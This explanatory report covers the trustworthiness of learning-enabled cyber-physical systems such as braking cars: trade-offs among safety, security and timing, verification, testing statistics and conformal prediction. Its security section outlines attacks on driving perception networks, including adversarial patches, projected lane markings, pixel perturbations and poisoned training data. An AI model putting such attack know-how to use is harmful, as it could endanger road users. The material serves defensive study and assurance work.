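# Trustworthy learning-enabled cyber-physical systems: safety, security and timing, and the trade-offs between them

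## What a learning-enabled cyber-physical system is, and what it means to trust one

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which computers sense the physical world and act on it. Examples include cars with automatic braking, drones, warehouse robots and electricity grids. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), written by a public working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes time in its definition. It says these systems join computation, communication, sensing and actuation to physical things to "fulfill time-sensitive functions". Such a system is learning-enabled when at least one part of its sensing or control gets its behaviour from training on data. That part, usually a neural network, is called the learned component. The physical thing under control, such as the car or the drone, is called the plant.

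People who rely on such a machine need it to avoid causing harm (safety), withstand attackers (security) and act on time (timing). Engineers often work on these needs in separate teams with separate methods. But all three depend on the same sensors, computing resources and brakes, so a change that helps with one can interfere with another.

### One control cycle

Automatic emergency braking shows how the parts of a cyber-physical system work together. In the simplified version used in *Ontology-Based Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Balduccini, Griffor and colleagues, 2018), sensors detect an object, the system uses the distance to that object to calculate how much braking torque to request, and the braking system converts the request into electric power and then into hydraulic pressure on the calipers.

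In a learning-enabled version of this system, a neural network sits between the camera and the calculation. This learned component turns each image into an estimate, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. A controller uses the estimate to compute the torque, and the brakes, which are the actuator, apply it. The car slows, so the distance to the pedestrian in the next image depends partly on what the brakes have just done. Larger systems also have a model of the surroundings and a planner between perception and action. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that information about uncertainty can be lost at each step. A network that assigns only a 60% probability to a pedestrian may output just the label "pedestrian", and the controller then cannot tell how uncertain the detection was.

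A wrong output enters this cycle at the learned component. The network receives an image unlike those it was trained on, perhaps of a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard, and classifies the road as empty. Nobody has attacked the car and no part has broken. The controller calculates correctly from the wrong output and requests no braking.

Attackers can manipulate an input earlier, at the camera or in front of it. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers can do this without touching the digital image, by placing a printed patch or a 3D-printed object in the scene. They can also attack through the operating system and the software libraries around the network. Engineers therefore begin with an attacker model,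 a statement of what an attacker knows, can reach and can change. A system needs different protection against someone who can stick a patch on a lamp post than against someone who can rewrite the network's parameters.

A delay anywhere along the chain can make an output late. The network may recognise the pedestrian correctly, but the answer arrives after its deadline, the latest time by which a computation must deliver its result. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels two metres in a tenth of a second, so a distance estimate delayed by that long is two metres out even though the network made no mistake.

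Nobody could tell from the brakes alone which of the three had happened, because in each case the force is too small or comes too late. The three need different remedies, however. More training data may help with the cardboard, but it will not by itself stop a determined attacker, and it does not shorten the delay.

### Trustworthiness as a property of the system

A network can cause or prevent harm only through the system it is part of, so trustworthiness belongs to the whole system in a stated setting. Zheng and colleagues argue that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly or fails safely when conditions change. Even a formal proof about a network helps only once someone has connected it to a requirement on the system. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment on this point, but the braking example supports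 their argument, since a network with perfect accuracy on test images could still produce its output too late.

Under an older definition, reproduced in the University of Pisa lecture slides *Dependability foundations*, a system is dependable if "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers". Because reliance must be justified, a car that has never hit anyone may still not merit trust if nobody can give grounds for expecting that record to continue.

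Authors disagree about which properties make up trustworthiness. Much of the later work starts from the list in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives one of the longest lists, with nine dimensions from safety to sustainability.

| List | Attributes | Where timing sits |
|---|---|---|
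| Avižienis and colleagues | Reliability, availability, safety, integrity, maintainability; security adds confidentiality | Not among the named attributes |
| NIST | Security, privacy, safety, reliability, resilience | A separate heading beside trustworthiness |
| Nesti and colleagues | Safety, security, time predictability | One of the three |
| *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* | Nine dimensions, with safety and security separate | Latency, paired with reliability, under "Control" |

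NIST lists trustworthiness and timing separately among its nine top-level "aspects" of a system, but the working group warns that they are not independent, so anyone who considers trustworthiness must also consider whether the timing is trustworthy. Timing also appears in the definitions of other attributes. Security, for example, includes availability, which the group defines as "timely and reliable access". The group considers jamming of GPS, from which many systems take their clock signal, the timing equivalent of a denial-of-service attack. It adds that a timing failure can make some systems unsafe. Timing therefore seems to have its own heading for convenience of classification, which gives no reason to think it is independent of the other attributes.

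The triad of Nesti and colleagues is the more useful list for the control cycle because its members correspond to the three ways the braking example went wrong. Nesti and colleagues do not claim that the triad is complete. Privacy also matters, but a car can leak all its camera footage and still drive perfectly. Reliability (stable performance in expected conditions) and resilience (withstanding unexpected conditions and recovering from them) apply to all three members of the triad.

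Balduccini and colleagues combine the attributes by logical conjunction. A system is trustworthy only if it satisfies every concern beneath trustworthiness, so excellent security cannot make up for a failure of safety. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies a similar rule to systems that restrict a device's access when they suspect a compromise, ranking only the options that pass every hard test. It also calls for logging the remaining risk from attackers, the lost capability and the physical stress on the plant separately, because a single trust score would hide which of them drove a decision. Requiring a system to pass every test seems right for minimum requirements, but it leaves open how to choose among designs that all pass, where many of the trade-offs arise.

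Researchers have not given the three attributes equal attention, though the size of the gap is hard to judge. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) classifies 496 guarantees from papers on cyber-physical systems and finds that 27% concern safety, 2% timing and 1% security. It attributes the low figures partly to its selection of papers, which did not concentrate on timing or security research. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much work exists in those fields, but they suggest that the papers it sampled rarely state a timing or security guarantee.

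### Safety and security differ in the source of harm

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), argues that this causes problems for engineers, and separates the two by where the harm comes from. Safety deals with failures, performance limits, disturbances and foreseeable misuse, while security deals with an adversary who has a goal and adapts. Unlike a faulty sensor, an attacker may well change behaviour in response to a check that engineers have added. Zhao also cites a shorthand from the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment and security the harm the environment does to the system. Zhao treats this as a memory aid, not a full definition.

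The two have hazards in common. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of slides on a hazard analysis method, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. For the braking car, being closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance is a hazard, even if the pedestrian jumps aside and there is no accident. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so this state is a hazard whether a patch, a blind spot or a delay caused it.

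A security failure can therefore defeat a safety argument. In Zhao's example, the developers of an automated vehicle claim to have a mitigation for every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that shifts a threshold in the perception system. Reviewers who asked only whether the list of hazards was complete would never have requested evidence about the signature check. Safety features can also weaken security. Remote diagnostic interfaces and emergency maintenance passwords are provided for safety, but each gives an attacker another possible way in.

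### A fast average does not meet a deadline

Meeting deadlines is different from being fast. Suppose one computer usually processes an image in 30 milliseconds but takes 150 milliseconds one time in 100, while a second computer always takes 80. The first averages about 31 milliseconds, so it is more than twice as fast. But if the deadline is 100 milliseconds and the system runs ten cycles a second, the first computer misses a deadline every ten seconds on average, while the second never does. Whether a single miss matters depends on the plant, since the next cycle may correct the error in time.

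According to Nesti and colleagues, graphics processors greatly reduce the average response time of neural networks but make the delays highly variable. The variation gets worse when several networks share one processor and compete for its caches, buses and memory. This cycle-to-cycle variation, called jitter, can degrade control and even make the plant unstable.

The deadline itself comes from physics. Let a car travel at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*. It needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, so the time left before the brakes must act is

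*t* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*.

Suppose a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared detects an obstacle 40 metres ahead. At 20 metres per second, it has 0.75 seconds to start braking if it is to stop in time. At 25 metres per second, it has less than 0.04 seconds. Increasing the speed by a quarter cuts the deadline by a factor of twenty, so a computer that was easily fast enough at the lower speed can be too slow at the higher one.

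This dependence on the physical state affects both safety and security work. *FSTPA-I*, a formal method for identifying hazards, requires the engineer to supply the timing properties of control actions along with the safety constraints. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) is about attestation, in which a device gives evidence that it is in a trustworthy state. Even a correct verdict is useless for a decision if it arrives after the car had to act. The paper examines whether the verdict is still valid for the decision that depends on it, given a response time derived from the physical situation as the system runs.

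### What training changes for assurance

Engineers set out the grounds for trusting a system in an assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes this as claims justified by an argument from evidence, and NIST adds an estimate of confidence. The top claim can be very broad. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), it is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Engineers break this claim into narrower ones. In NIST's scheme, each branch ends with a single property, a design meant to achieve it, and a test, and someone has to argue that the design and test are enough to establish the property.

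Training causes problems at the bottom of the branches, first because nobody can write the property down completely. A programmer can specify that a valve must open above a certain pressure, but no one has a rule for which arrays of pixel values contain a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues observe that safety requirements concern objects, distances and how these change over time, not pixels or a network's internal features. In practice, developers use labelled examples in place of the missing specification, and these cover only the cases someone thought to collect.

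A network's behaviour also depends on its training data. One that performs well on images like those in its training set may fail on road images that differ from them, a mismatch called distribution shift. Test results therefore support a claim only within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, and only so far as the tests represent that domain. Retraining can change behaviour that the developers did not intend to change, so evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

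The third difficulty comes from the software and hardware that neural networks usually run on, rather than from learning itself. Nesti and colleagues describe networks built with frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, whose developers did not follow safety- or security-related programming practices. These run on Linux with many third-party libraries, on hardware designed for the best average performance. Each library is a possible target for attack, and the average-case design produces the variable delays. An engineer could instead run a small network on a simple processor with predictable timing, but would probably give up some accuracy or speed. Nesti and colleagues keep the usual software and hardware, treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and build protection around it. They tried this approach on a pendulum and a rover.

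### Three senses of "trade-off"

NIST's working group expected the attributes to conflict. A cybersecurity measure may reduce safety, and fixing the safety problem may then weaken cybersecurity, resilience or reliability. The group models the combination of two concerns as the union of the properties each requires, and leaves any conflicts between those properties to be resolved in requirements analysis. It predicts that designers will meet these conflicts but provides no measurements of them. The word "trade-off" also covers at least three different situations.

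A car that receives a radio warning from the vehicle in front can check the warning's digital signature before braking. The check delays braking, but without it the car will sometimes obey a forged warning. Faster hardware shortens the check but cannot eliminate the delay. Braking gently during the check is a compromise, since the car brakes too little if the warning is real and brakes unnecessarily if it is forged. This is a true trade-off because no available design improves both security and timeliness. Formally, a true trade-off holds at a design *x* when no available design *y* has both *S*(*y*) > *S*(*x*) and *T*(*y*) > *T*(*x*), where *S* and *T* measure security and timeliness. New hardware or a new algorithm can enlarge the set of available designs, so a trade-off that holds now may not hold later.

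Suppose the signature check and the neural network run on the same processor, so that each delays the other. A second processor removes this conflict but adds expense, weight and power consumption. The two attributes therefore compete for the same limited resources. Most work on scheduling deals with this kind of trade-off. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* describes the tension between security mechanisms and timing guarantees as a mature subject in real-time systems, with frameworks that schedule security tasks subject to real-time guarantees.

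Or suppose the check waits in a queue behind routine logging, and the car acts on an unverified warning whenever the check runs out of time. Moving the check to the front of the queue makes the car both quicker and harder to fool. The original design was poor, and fixing it required no trade-off between security and timing.

Measuring a system before and after a change does not show which of these situations applies. If an experimenter adds a defence to one system and records ten milliseconds of extra delay, the result is consistent with all three. The delay may not even reduce timeliness in the sense that matters, because a cycle that took 80 milliseconds against a deadline of 100 now takes 90 and still meets it. Establishing a true trade-off requires proving, under stated assumptions, that no design does better on both counts, or at least searching widely among the alternatives without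 finding one.

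## How safety is specified and measured

To show that a signature check or a larger network makes a car less safe, an engineer needs a measure of safety that applies to the whole car. The engineer starts with a hazard, such as being closer to an obstacle than the stopping distance, and derives a safety requirement from it (the car must always stay at least its stopping distance from obstacles). The engineer then turns the requirement into a property precise enough for a computer to check against a recording or a model of the car's motion. A mathematical proof or repeated testing can provide evidence for the property. Both depend on assumptions, which papers often leave unstated.

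### From a hazard to a checkable property

A cruise-control problem from an annual competition shows what such a property looks like. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare tools that try to prove properties of control loops containing a neural network. In this problem, a network controls a car that is following another at about 30 metres per second, and the car in front suddenly brakes. The hazard is following too closely. The property is

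*D*(*t*) ≥ 10 + 1.4 *v*(*t*) at every time *t* from 0 to 5 seconds,

where *D* is the gap in metres and *v* is the speed of the following car. At 30 metres per second, the car must stay at least 52 metres behind.

The choices of quantity, threshold, duration and starting conditions each affect how much a proof shows. The threshold here is stricter than avoiding a collision, so a violation does not mean a crash. The duration, however, is easy to satisfy. According to the competition's equations, a following car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds, even from the least favourable start, and would violate the requirement only after more than six. A five-second proof therefore rules out little except a network that speeds up at the wrong moment.

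*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 186 studies and found that uncertainty about safety and specifications was the most common category, ahead of uncertainty about the environment or models.

The property gives a safety margin as well as a verdict. The margin is the smallest value of *D* − 10 − 1.4*v* during the run. If it is negative, the car broke the requirement. Otherwise, it shows how much room was left. Signal temporal logic, a formal notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, lets engineers calculate such a margin for much more complicated properties. Anyone studying a trade-off needs a number like this, because a security measure may reduce the margin from 20 metres to 2 without changing the verdict.

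### Why a network's accuracy does not settle it

Suppose a network misses the pedestrian in 1% of test images. The car in the earlier braking example had 0.75 seconds to start braking, enough time for seven images at ten a second. If errors in successive images were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all seven would be 0.01⁷, or one in 100 trillion. But if the errors come from the pedestrian's appearance, as with the sheet of cardboard, the network may miss all seven whenever it misses the first, so the chance could be as high as one in 100. Accuracy measured on separate images is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

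A safety verdict can also depend on when a network's output takes effect. In another problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a network has to bring a pendulum's angle into a safe range within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools prove that it does so when the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. A fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse a network that updates continuously. Under that assumption, a simulation from one corner of the starting set shows the same network failing, because the pendulum reaches the safe range too late. The network gives the same output for a given input in both cases, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. Both results concern equations, not a physical pendulum.

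A test set is also fixed, whereas a car's actions determine what its camera sees next. A network that steers slightly too far left takes the car to positions that may be rare in the training data, where its next error may be larger. Zheng and colleagues argue that accuracy, the variety of test inputs, and neural coverage (how much of a network the tests activate) all give little evidence about system-level safety.

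### Proving the property with closed-loop reachability

Closed-loop reachability calculates with whole sets of states, whereas simulating a car from a thousand starting states leaves all the states in between unchecked. The loop is closed because the network's output moves the plant (here, the car), which changes the network's next input.

In a toy example of the method, a robot rolls towards a wall. Once a second, a single-neuron network reads the distance *d* in metres and sets the speed to *u* = 0.5 × max(0, *d* − 2) metres per second. The robot holds that speed for one second, so its new distance is *d* − *u*. The property is that the distance never falls below 0.5 metres.

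1. Start with a set of states. Here the robot is somewhere between 6 and 10 metres from the wall.
2. Bound the network's outputs over the whole set. Since *d* − 2 lies between 4 and 8, the speed lies between 2 and 4.
3. Propagate the set through the plant's dynamics. The new distance is at least 6 − 4 = 2 metres and at most 10 − 2 = 8.
4. Check that the new set misses the unsafe set. It contains no distance below 0.5, so the calculation returns to step 2 with the new set.

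In the second round, the speed lies between 0 and 3 and the new distance between −1 and 8. The check fails, although the robot is in no danger. The robot travels at 4 metres per second only when it is 10 metres away, but step 3 combined that speed with a distance of 6. Treating distance and speed as unrelated made the set too large, and the second round made it larger still. Such a set contains every state that the robot reaches, but it can also contain states that the robot never reaches. Passing the check therefore proves that the robot is safe, but failing it does not show whether the robot is safe or not.

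One remedy is to divide the starting set and analyse each piece separately. Splitting it once, at 8 metres, is enough here.

| Time | True distances (m) | Calculated with one set | Calculated with two sets, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| After 1 second | 4 to 6 | 2 to 8 | 3 to 7 |
| After 2 seconds | 3 to 4 | −1 to 8 | 1 to 6 |

Another remedy is to track how the speed depends on the distance. CROWN-Reach, one of the competing tools, bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input instead of by two fixed numbers. It then combines these bounds with Taylor models, which enclose the plant's motion using a polynomial plus an error term. A real plant moves continuously, so the tools must enclose its path between updates as well as at each update. For five seconds of cruise control with an update every tenth of a second, they repeat the loop 50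 times.

The tools return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the calculated sets never touch the unsafe set, "falsified" means the tool found an initial state from which the system violates the property, and "unknown" covers all other cases. CORA, one of these tools, begins by simulating random runs. If a run violates the property, CORA analyses it again with sets, because numerical error in the ordinary simulation could have produced the violation.

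All these proofs cover only a fixed length of time. A proof without a time limit needs an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside it. In the toy example, any distance *d* of at least 2 metres leads to a new distance of 0.5*d* + 1, which is again at least 2. A robot that starts at least 2 metres away therefore never comes closer than that. In one benchmark, tools check arguments of this kind for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The benchmark belongs to a different competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

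### How large a system the tools can handle

Most of that second competition concerns networks in isolation. A typical task is to prove that no small change to a given picture alters the label a network assigns to it, or to find a change that does. The networks range from about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million, though a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool proved anything about it. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks in the main track within their time limits, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample.

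Proofs can be slow even for fairly small networks. In preparing one benchmark, its proposer ran 60,000 checks on six image classifiers trained to resist small changes, allowing each check 1,000 seconds. About 5% ended without an answer. For small colour pictures, a wider network was right more often than a narrower one (85.4% against 83.5%), but the tool could certify fewer of its answers (60.3% against 66.0%). Here too, accuracy is a poor guide to what can be proved. Certified accuracy also depends partly on the tool. The wider network had over twice as many unanswered checks, and if all the unanswered checks on both networks eventually succeeded, it would lead by about 75% to 73%.

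The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues record at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner and 94 for the fourth-placed tool. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

Tools can handle only much smaller systems when they analyze a neural network in closed loop with the plant it controls. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, no network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest plants have 12 state variables.

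| Problem | Updates in the run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | All four tools prove the property, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 50 | Two tools prove it, one in 33 seconds and one in 58 minutes; a third succeeds only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each direction |
| Pole balancing on a cart | About 500 | One tool proves it, from a starting set 40% as wide in each of four directions |
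| Spacecraft docking | 40 | No tool proves it in full; one succeeds with half the range of starting velocities |

The number of neurons is a poor measure of how hard a system is to verify. The pole problem has a small network but a fast loop, and the overestimate in the calculated sets grows with each update. Reducing the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions leaves less than 3% of its volume. The docking problem is hard because the property to verify is a nonlinear speed limit that depends on distance.

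The cruise-control network also receives the gap and the speeds as exact numbers, so a proof about it does not cover perception errors, such as failing to detect a pedestrian in a camera image. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers put a second network in front of the controller to generate a camera image from the aircraft's position and heading. Verification tools can then treat the two as one network with four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for variation in the scene. The proof then includes perception, but only for images that the second network can generate. It does not cover foggy scenes, for example, if the network never generates them.

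### How many failure-free trials are enough

Where a proof is out of reach, engineers can test the system. Suppose they run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true probability of failure in each trial were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability is below *p*, they need this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

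The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one failure occurs. The 95% confidence level means that a system that fails with probability *p* or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20.

Civil aviation aims for at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same calculation, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without a failure. That would take one vehicle 342,000 years of continuous operation, or a fleet of 10,000 vehicles running 12 hours a day 68 years. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, since retraining the network restarts the count.

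Suppose a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail in the same hour. If their failures are independent, each safeguard can fail about once in 30,000 hours and a catastrophe will still occur only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can demonstrate the 30,000-hour rate with roughly 100,000 hours of testing for each safeguard. This reduction in testing depends entirely on independence. If both safeguards run on one processor, a single delay can disable them together. Simulation can also supply billions of test hours, but the results describe the simulator, and a thousand variations on one junction don't count as independent trials.

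### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Once a robotaxi fleet is on public roads, its safety can also be measured by comparing its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Fatal crashes are too rare for this comparison to reveal much at first. Suppose human drivers on comparable roads have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 37% chance of completing its first 100 million miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

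Analysts can get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events, such as crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 such crashes over the distance the fleet has covered, and the fleet has had five. A fleet no safer than the human drivers would have five or fewer less than once in 10,000 times.

But the result depends heavily on the figure of 20. Robotaxis operate in chosen areas, and may avoid motorways or bad weather that an average driver cannot. If human drivers in the same places and at the same hours would have had only 10 crashes, a fleet no safer than they are would have five or fewer about 7% of the time. The figure of 20 could also be too low, because people do not report every minor crash, while a robotaxi records its own. Driving more miles reduces the random error but does not correct a poorly chosen comparison group.

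Even a fair comparison covers only miles already driven, usually by several versions of the software, in the cities where the fleet operated, and sometimes with help from remote staff. It is also weak evidence about the risk of a failure that would affect every vehicle on the same day, such as one caused by a malicious software update.

### Conformal prediction

If a network estimates that a pedestrian is 40 metres away, the controller has to allow for how wrong that estimate could be. Fleet statistics don't help with a single decision like this. Conformal prediction uses the network's past errors to calculate a margin of error for the estimate, and engineers can apply it without understanding the network.

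Engineers collect *n* examples that the network did not see in training and record the size of its error on each. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and choose the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate they will accept. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th error. If that error is 3 metres and the network estimates a distance of 40 metres, the system reports "37 to 43 metres" instead, and the controller can plan for 37. This guarantees that the true distance lies within the reported range with probability at least 1 − α, here 90%.

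This follows from exchangeability, the assumption that the old examples and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is a 90% probability that it is among the smallest 90, in which case the true distance is within the range. The argument holds for any network, but an inaccurate one produces ranges too wide to be useful.

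The 90% is an average over all situations. If one image in ten comes from night driving, the ranges could contain the true distance in 94% of daytime images but only 54% of night-time images and still average 90%. The guarantee also covers only one prediction, whereas a drive involves thousands. Successive images from one drive are too similar to each other to be exchangeable with images from other drives. Engineers can instead treat each drive as one example and record its largest error. The range then holds for a whole new drive with probability 90%, but collecting 99 examples requires 99 drives.

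A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the engineers collected their examples in clear weather and a fifth of later drives are in fog that always pushes the error beyond 3 metres, coverage falls from 90% to 72%. In general, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. For camera images, nobody knows that distance in advance. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* gives the absence of distribution shift as its example of an assumption linking a proof to the real world, and warns that a safety monitor built on conformal prediction loses its guarantee when that assumption fails.

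The system can cause the shift itself. A controller that uses the ranges will brake earlier than the one that drove when the engineers collected the examples, so the camera records different scenes. Zheng and colleagues favour specifying conformal bounds, and the conditions under which they should hold, in the interface between perception and planning. This defines when other components should stop relying on the range, though it does not prevent a shift.

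### The assumptions behind a guarantee

Proofs and statistical bounds apply to a model, a dataset or both. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* explains when they extend to a real machine. If the model and data have a property, and the assumptions linking them to the machine and its surroundings are true, then the machine has the corresponding property. The paper reviews 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024, and extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from them. A guarantee can have several labels, so the percentages quoted earlier for safety, timing and security are shares of 496 labels, not of the 321 guarantees.

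Of the labels given to assumptions, 54% concern modelling, such as whether a set of equations describes the plant well enough, and only 8.5% concern sensing and perception. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of performance or feasibility (that a valid plan exists), even though missing an obstacle is an obvious way for a vehicle to become unsafe. Many analyses seem to assume accurate sensing. The survey contrasts them with a proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, who claim safety only if the number of missing measurements in any window of a given length does not exceed a stated limit.

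Assumptions about neural networks were rare as well, and most either described training or limited how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. More often, the papers treated the network as just another smooth function within the model, so a reader cannot tell whether the guarantee would still hold if a different network were used. Many safety guarantees also held only from a stated set of starting conditions. The cruise-control proof, for example, allows each car's starting speed to vary by only 0.2 metres per second.

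These counts cover only the assumptions that researchers write down. Papers have page limits, so researchers may have checked assumptions that they left out. The labels were also assigned by hand, and the study acknowledges that its broad modelling category may include assumptions that belong under sensing or neural networks.

The survey recommends that papers state the conditions their guarantees need from sensors, such as limits on noise and delay and a minimum detection rate for objects that matter to safety, and show how the result changes as these get worse. For guarantees that involve chance, it recommends giving two probabilities, one for the data collected beforehand and one for the runs that follow:

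Pr(data) [ Pr(runs) [property holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The calculation for failure-free trials fits this form, with α equal to *p* and δ equal to 0.05. Stating both numbers makes it harder to mistake 95% confidence in a test for a 95% chance that the next drive is safe.

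## How security is specified and measured

A security requirement can use the same property as a safety requirement, such as the minimum gap in the cruise-control problem. But an attacker looks for conditions in which the property fails, so a security requirement must also state what the attacker can do, and any measurement of security depends on that statement.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability in a control loop

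Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, list three security requirements that these systems share with ordinary computers. Confidentiality means protecting sensitive data and operations from unauthorised access, integrity means preventing malicious changes to data or operations, and availability means protecting the system's function from disruption.

In a braking car, a forged distance reading is a loss of integrity, and it may make the car brake wrongly within a fraction of a second. A genuine reading that an attacker delays past its deadline is a loss of availability, even if it arrives complete. Someone using an office computer would hardly notice the same delay. A loss of confidentiality does not itself change how the car moves, but an attacker who steals a copy of the car's neural network can test attacks on it in private until one works.

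Integrity is also harder to protect than in an office. A digital signature can show that an image came from the car's own camera and that nobody altered it on the way, but the image will still be misleading if someone has projected false lane markings onto the road. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about groups of communicating robots and vehicles, where a machine with a valid identity may still behave badly. The paper distinguishes security, the ability to detect or prevent an attack, from resilience, the ability to overcome one, and notes that a system can sometimes overcome an attack without detecting it.

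### What an attacker model has to state

A detection rate means little without a description of the attacks used to measure it. A detector that catches 99% of crude forgeries might catch none made by an attacker who knows how the detector works.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, give an unusually full attacker model for their tests on small research cars. Their attacker has already broken in, knows the network's parameters, and can read and change the data passing between camera, network and motors. The attacker can also delay or drop images, but can't touch the hardware and wants to avoid notice. The cars drive at 1 to 2 metres per second and have no defences. The results show how much harm can follow a break-in, but not how hard it is to break in.

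The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's internal parameters, and in a black-box attack they know only its outputs, or less. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists black-box attacks on traffic-sign recognition that use projectors, lasers and shadows, so keeping the network secret is a weak defence by itself. It also matters whether the attacker knows about the defence. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for attacks on driving systems but tests it only against attackers who don't know it is there. The paper argues that evading the detector would take very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals, which is plausible but untested.

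### Where an attacker can act

| Place | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and the scene | Objects, light or signals that reach a sensor | Being nearby |
| Networks | Messages between sensors, computers and actuators | A connection to the network |
| Software stack beneath the model | The operating system, libraries or other programs | Code running on the machine |
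| Training data | The examples from which the network learns | A way into data collection or labelling |
| The model's inputs | The numbers passed to the network | Code running between sensor and network |

An attacker who alters the physical scene needs the least access but has the least control. A printed patch has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, but it need not cover the object that the network misses. Rossolini, Abbasi and colleagues report in *Research on Trustworthy and Secure AI at the RETIS Lab, SSSUP* that altered content in one part of an image can cause errors in a distant part, and they have built attacks into roadside billboards. Other sensors are also vulnerable. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) cite in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* an earlier demonstration of how to falsify the speed measurements of anti-lock brakes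 so that the driver loses control.

An attacker who can change the model's inputs directly can alter each pixel separately, by amounts too small to see. One who controls the software stack can simply replace the network's output, and making the network more robust does not prevent this. An attacker can also poison the training data long before the car is on the road. Tests on ordinary images may miss an error planted this way if only an unusual pattern triggers it. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) lists poisoning alongside evasion (fooling a finished model), model stealing and inference attacks. An attacker can also leave every value intact and change only when it arrives, which this report covers later with other attacks on timing.

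A system can be robust in one of these places and weak in another. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked several driving planners. One planner lost at most 3.3% of its score to printed patches but did much worse when the attack altered pixels digitally. The paper attributes the small loss to the limits of patches, not to general robustness in the planner.

Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks in different places affected their cars differently. False lane markings and forged steering commands changed the steering a great deal but added little computation. Delaying or dropping images lowered the frame rate and hardly changed the steering. An attack that altered pixels in many small steps changed the steering and slowed the processing. Monitors might use these differences to identify an attack. But the pixel attack slowed the processing because the attack program ran inside the car's own control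 loop, so an attacker who prepared the changes elsewhere might avoid the slowdown.

### Measuring the learned component

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs a network still gets right after an attacker alters them within a stated limit. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 360 of those, its accuracy under attack is 54%. The attack success rate is 40% if the experimenters count only images the network first got right, and 46% if they count every wrong label among the 1,000 images.

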